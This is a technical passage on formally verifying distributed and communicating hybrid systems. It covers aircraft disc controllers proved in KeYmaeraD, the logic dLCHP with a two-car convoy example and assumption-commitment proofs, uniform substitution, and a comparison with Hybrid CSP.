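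Loos, Renshaw and Platzer removed these jumps in *Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers* (2013). Their aircraft fly at constant speed, stay within a maximum turning rate, and circle separately instead of sharing a roundabout. An aircraft with speed v and maximum turning rate Ω can fly a circle of radius v/Ω. At 200 metres per second and 0.05 radians (about three degrees) per second, that radius is 4 kilometres.

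In the controller called Big Disc, each aircraft reserves a disc of twice that radius around itself. When the edges of two discs are p apart, both discs stop moving and each aircraft circles inside its own. Aircraft that stay inside their discs are therefore always at least p apart. If a third aircraft approaches, it has to stop its own disc in time, while those already circling can carry on.

The other controller, Small Discs, halves the radius and places the disc to the left or right of the aircraft. This lets aircraft fly closer together, and an aircraft can sometimes avoid a manoeuvre by switching its disc to the other side. It must first check that there is room, and the model allows only one aircraft to switch at a time.

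For both controllers, Loos and colleagues proved in KeYmaeraD that no two aircraft ever come closer than p. The number of aircraft is arbitrary but, unlike in the roundabout, stays fixed during a run. Flight is two-dimensional, and the discs must start far enough apart. The model leaves out the reaction time included for the cars, so every aircraft begins to circle without delay before the discs get too close. The theorems concern only safety, so they would still hold if the aircraft circled forever.

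### Tools for QdL in 2026

Suitable software for repeating or extending these proofs is hard to find. Carnegie Mellon University's page on *KeYmaeraD* lists the prover as outdated and recommends its successor, KeYmaera X, for ordinary hybrid systems. For distributed hybrid systems, the page refers users to the older KeYmaera, which implements only part of QdL, according to Symbolaris' *Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems*.

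KeYmaera X is maintained, and LS-Lab (2025) released version 5.1.2 in July of that year. It supports hybrid systems and hybrid games, but KIT's *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems* mentions QdL only as an extension that should be possible to add. There appears to be no maintained prover for full QdL. Rerunning the aircraft proofs would require reviving KeYmaeraD, which is written in Scala 2.9, a 2011 version of the programming language.

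## A two-car convoy that loses messages: the logic of communicating hybrid programs

In QdL, all cars share one program and take each of its steps at the same moment. Brieger and colleagues point out that real systems often combine parts whose controllers differ, do not run in lockstep and communicate unreliably. In their logic, dLCHP, each agent therefore has its own program. dLCHP keeps the hybrid programs, box formulas and proof rules of dL and adds three kinds of step:

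| Step | Written | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Send | `ch!e` | the value of e goes out on channel ch |
| Receive | `ch?x` | x takes a value from channel ch |
| Parallel composition | `α ∥ β` | α and β run side by side for the same length of time |

Neither program may read or write a variable that the other changes, so they can influence each other only through messages. A message takes no time, and it passes only if all programs that use the channel agree on its value and its time. Runs in which they disagree are excluded. Receiving a message with `ch?x` is therefore equivalent to setting x to an arbitrary value and then sending it, since only a value that matches the sender's leads to a run. To model a delay, one can add a third program between the two that holds each message for a while before passing it on.

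All programs also share one global time. They must run for the same total time, but they can divide it differently, so one car may go through five rounds of control while the other goes through one.

### The convoy

The main example is a convoy of two cars. The leader changes its speed now and then and sends the new speed to the follower, but this message may get lost. As a safeguard, the follower measures its distance to the leader at least every ε seconds. With some names changed, the programs in *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* are:

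```
follower:   ( (hear ∪ measure);  xF' = vF, w' = 1 & w ≤ ε )*
  hear:       vel?u;  if d > εV then vF := u
  measure:    pos?m;  d := m − xF;  w := 0;
              if d ≤ εV then ( vF := *;  ?0 ≤ vF < d/ε )

leader:     ( (announce ∪ report);  xL' = vL )*
  announce:   vL := *;  ?0 ≤ vL ≤ V;  ( vel!vL ∪ skip )
  report:     pos!xL
```

Here `vL := *` sets vL to an arbitrary value, `skip` does nothing, and V is the top speed. The choice `vel!vL ∪ skip` models message loss. A proof has to cover both options every time, so it doesn't depend on how often messages get lost. The position reports, by contrast, are reliable. The clock w stops the follower's motion after ε seconds without a report. Time passes for both cars or for neither, so the model contains no run in which a report is late. The highway proof also relied on guaranteed updates.

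Let ε be 1 second and V be 30 metres per second, and suppose the follower measures a distance of 20 metres. This is less than εV, so the follower must choose a speed below 20 metres per second. It must also ignore any speed message until the next measurement, even if the leader is pulling away at 30 metres per second. If the follower adopted that speed, and the leader then stopped but the message reporting the stop was lost, the follower would reach the leader after 0.67 seconds, before the next measurement.

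The restriction soon ends if the leader keeps going. With the follower at 19 metres per second and the leader at 30, the distance grows to 31 metres after one second. The follower may then obey speed messages again, because even at top speed it covers only 30 metres before the next measurement.

Speeds change instantly in this model. If the leader stops just as the follower measures a distance of 31 metres and adopts a speed of 30 metres per second, the follower is one metre away a second later and immediately slows to less than 1 metre per second. A real car braking at 5 metres per second squared would need 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. The convoy is a test of reasoning about lost messages, and its distances are far too short for a road.

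The safety claim is:

```
ε ≥ 0 ∧ w = 0 ∧ 0 ≤ vF ≤ d/ε ∧ vF ≤ V ∧ vL ≥ 0 ∧ xF + d < xL
    →  [follower ∥ leader] xF < xL
```

The claim in the original 2023 version is false because it lacked the conditions vL ≥ 0 and w = 0. Without them, the leader could start by reversing into the follower, or the clock could start far below zero, which would delay the first position report.

### Recording the messages

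A proof about one car needs a way to refer to the messages that car exchanges with the other. A recorder variable h stores every message so far, with its channel, value and time. If the leader announces a speed of 25 after 0.3 seconds and reports position 140 after 0.8 seconds, h contains the entries (vel, 25, 0.3) and (pos, 140, 0.8). The expression h↓pos keeps only the entries for the channel pos, and val(h↓pos) is the value in the last of these entries, 140.

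The proof rule for sending can't simply copy dL's rule for the assignment x := e, which replaces x with e in the claim that follows. The copied rule would handle a send step by replacing h with "h, then this message". Suppose a program sends 1 and then 2. The first replacement turns h into "h, 1" in the final claim. The second replaces the h in that expression and gives "h, 2, 1", which has the messages in the wrong order.

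The rule fails because the history between the two messages has no name. dLCHP names this history h₀ after the first message, and the rest of the program records into h₀ instead of h. A proof can therefore proceed in the order the program runs. The later article uses one fixed recorder and renames the history with quantifiers. It also drops the separate global time variable and records how long the programs run as messages on a reserved channel.

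### Assumptions and commitments

The follower is safe only if the speeds it receives are between 0 and V. If it received a speed of 50 while 31 metres behind a stopped leader, it would crash. Its proof therefore has to assume something about the leader's messages, and the leader's proof has to guarantee it. dLCHP expresses both with the assumption-commitment box

```
[α]{A,C} ψ
```

in which A is the assumption about incoming messages and C the commitment about outgoing ones. The formula makes two claims about every run of α:

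- C holds at the start and after each message, provided that A held at every earlier point in the history.
- If the run finishes and A held throughout, including after the last message, then ψ holds at the end.

A and C may refer to the recorder but not to the variables that α changes, since other programs cannot see those.

The word "earlier" prevents a circular argument. Suppose a program sends the value of y, where y = 0, and the assumption A and commitment C are both the statement "if there has been a message on ch, the last one was 1". The commitment is false once the program sends 0. But if the assumption could include the message just sent, we could assume that this message was 1 and conclude that it was 1. Another program's proof could then rely on a 1 that never arrives. When the assumption covers only earlier messages, it is true before the program sends anything, so the commitment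 would have to hold after the program sends 0, which is impossible because the last message is then not 1.

### One proof per car

To prove a claim about two parallel programs, one gives each of them a contract:

| Car | Assumes | Commits to | Claim about position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | speeds it receives are between 0 and V | nothing | it is behind the last position the leader reported |
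| Leader | nothing | speeds it sends are between 0 and V | it is not behind the last position it reported |

Together, the two claims about position imply xF < xL. Before the first report, the leader's starting position takes the place of the reported one.

The leader's half is easy. The leader sends only speeds that pass the test 0 ≤ vL ≤ V, and since it never reverses, it can't fall behind a position it has already reported.

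The follower's half needs an invariant. Let u be the highest speed the follower may reach before its next measurement, which is V if d > εV and its current speed otherwise. The invariant is that vF is at most u and

```
xF + (ε − w)·u  <  last reported position
```

In words, even at speed u, the follower would still be behind the reported position when the next measurement is due. A speed message preserves this condition, because the new speed is at most V by assumption if d > εV, and the follower ignores the message otherwise. A measurement re-establishes it, because the follower will cover less than d in the next ε seconds. Driving preserves it too, because in t seconds xF grows by at most t·u and the other term shrinks by exactly t·u.

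(The published invariant has d/ε in place of u. This is slightly too strong, because both sides are equal at the moment of a measurement, and a round may end before any time has passed.)

Two conditions allow the halves to be combined. The first is compatibility, which means that each program's commitment, together with whatever is known about the outside world, must imply the other's assumption. In the convoy, the leader's commitment and the follower's assumption are the same formula. When two programs rely on each other's commitments, the argument is still sound because each guarantee depends only on earlier messages.

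The second condition is noninterference, which keeps a contract proved for one program true when the other runs beside it. Suppose α sends a message on one channel, and its contract says that another channel, ch, is silent. If β sends on ch, the contract becomes false. The rule therefore forbids β from changing any variable that α's contract mentions, and from using any channel it mentions unless α uses that channel too. Shared channels are allowed because α takes part in every message on them, so its proof already covers those messages.

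With this condition in place, one short axiom does most of the work:

```
[α]ψ  →  [α ∥ β]ψ
```

The axiom holds because β cannot add to the part of α's behaviour that ψ describes and can only rule out runs in which the two programs disagree. One applies the axiom once for each car and then combines the results.

### Moving the checks into one rule

In this form, the axiom is a schema, a pattern that stands for infinitely many formulas, one for each choice of α, β and ψ. Some of these formulas are false, so the noninterference condition has to exclude them. A prover with many schemas needs code to check each such condition, and an error in any of this code can let the prover "prove" something false.

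*Uniform Substitution for Dynamic Logic with Communicating Hybrid Programs* (Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer, 2023) replaces the schemata with a finite list of fixed formulas that contain placeholders. A single rule, uniform substitution, fills in the placeholders and performs all the checks. The idea comes from the logician Alonzo Church, and Platzer had already adapted it to dL.

A simple formula shows what the rule has to check. In

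```
p  →  [x := 5] p
```

p is a placeholder for a statement that does not depend on x. If we replaced p with x = 3, the result would be false, because x = 3 is no longer true after the assignment. Uniform substitution detects this by going through the formula once and keeping a list of the variables that the programs have changed so far. When it reaches the second p, x is on the list, so it rejects the replacement.

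For dLCHP, this list must include channels as well as variables, since a claim can depend on what happened on a channel. Placeholders for programs also need limits on which variables and channels they may write to, and these limits build noninterference into the parallel axiom. Parallel programs require an extra pass because the changes one program makes restrict what the other may contain.

In one of the paper's examples, α sends 1 on a channel gh, β sends 2 on ch, and the claim about α refers to messages on ch. The rule does not apply here, because β could change whether the claim is true. If α first receives a message on ch, the rule applies with the same β, because α now takes part in that communication.

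Brieger and colleagues demonstrate the calculus on a small cruise control. A controller sends target speeds between 0 and V, and the vehicle picks the acceleration that would bring it to the target in ε seconds. If the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, the target is 30 and ε is 1, it accelerates at 10 metres per second squared and reaches the target after one second. The claim is that its speed always stays between 0 and V. Unlike the convoy model, this one has speed changing continuously, but it has only one car and so does not cover collisions.

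The practical benefit is a small kernel, the part of a prover whose correctness every proof depends on. Uniform substitution helped reduce the kernel from 105,000 lines of code in KeYmaera to 2,000 in KeYmaera X, and Brieger and colleagues expect it to stay about that size after adding dLCHP. In 2023 they knew of no tool for assumption-commitment reasoning, but said that implementing their logic in KeYmaera X was "only one step away". The original convoy proof was therefore done by hand. A prover would have rejected it because of both its missing starting conditions and its invariant.

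### Is one proof per program always enough?

Splitting a system into contracts could lose information, because some safety claims may depend on the exact order in which two programs send their messages. It isn't obvious that separate contracts can always capture that order.

Like QdL, dLCHP cannot be complete outright, but *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* proves that it is complete relative to the first-order logic of differential equations extended with message histories. In particular, the calculus can always derive the safety of a parallel system from claims about its parts.

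The proof needs contracts that are strong enough, but the strongest true statement about where a program can end up is too strong. Suppose there has been no message on channel dh, and α sends something on ch. The strongest statement about α then includes "there has still been no message on dh", which becomes false as soon as β receives something on dh. The proof therefore weakens each statement to allow for any messages that the other program might exchange in between. Together, the two weakened statements still describe exactly the states that both programs can reach in parallel.

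In the worst case, such contracts list every possible order of the messages, so the theorem guarantees that a proof by contracts exists, but not that it is short. The convoy proof is short because it does not depend on the order of most messages.

A second theorem removes message histories from the oracle by encoding them as real numbers, much as the completeness proof for QdL encodes sequences of states. dLCHP is then complete relative to the same logic of differential equations as dL. In this sense, parallel hybrid systems are no harder to reason about than single ones. Both theorems also cover claims that a parallel system *can* reach some state, which the 2023 papers left out. These claims are harder to split into claims about each program, because each program may be able to reach its goal alone, but all of them must do so with the same history of messages and durations.

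### The dispute with Hybrid CSP

dLCHP's closest competitor is Hybrid CSP, which adds differential equations to the process calculus CSP. Brieger and colleagues make two criticisms of it, the first about how it models motion. In Hybrid CSP, a differential equation runs until its condition fails, whereas in dLCHP it may stop at any time. Two parallel Hybrid CSP programs whose conditions fail at different moments may therefore have no duration in common. The combined system then has no runs, so every safety claim about it is trivially true.

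Their second criticism is that the proof systems for Hybrid CSP are not compositional, meaning that they do not really reduce a system to its parts. When these proof systems combine two programs, they list every order in which the messages could occur. If each program exchanges ten messages on its own channels, there are 184,756 possible orders.

*A Generalized Hybrid Hoare Logic* (2023) presents what it calls a compositional proof system for Hybrid CSP, with completeness results relative to continuous and to discrete systems. The proof system describes each program by its history of messages and waiting times, and uses explicit synchronization rules to combine these histories.

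The two sides probably mean different things by "compositional". The Hybrid CSP system lets one reason about each program separately before combining the histories. Brieger and colleagues also want a contract to be able to leave out most of a program's history, so that one need not consider the possible orders. Their completeness proof still lists all orders in the worst case, so dLCHP's advantage is in systems where a coarse contract is enough, such as the convoy.

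Tools for Hybrid CSP have also improved. The uniform substitution paper noted that the prover HHLPy handled only sequential programs. *HHLPar* (2024) presents an automated prover for parallel programs, based on a logic whose soundness proof was checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.
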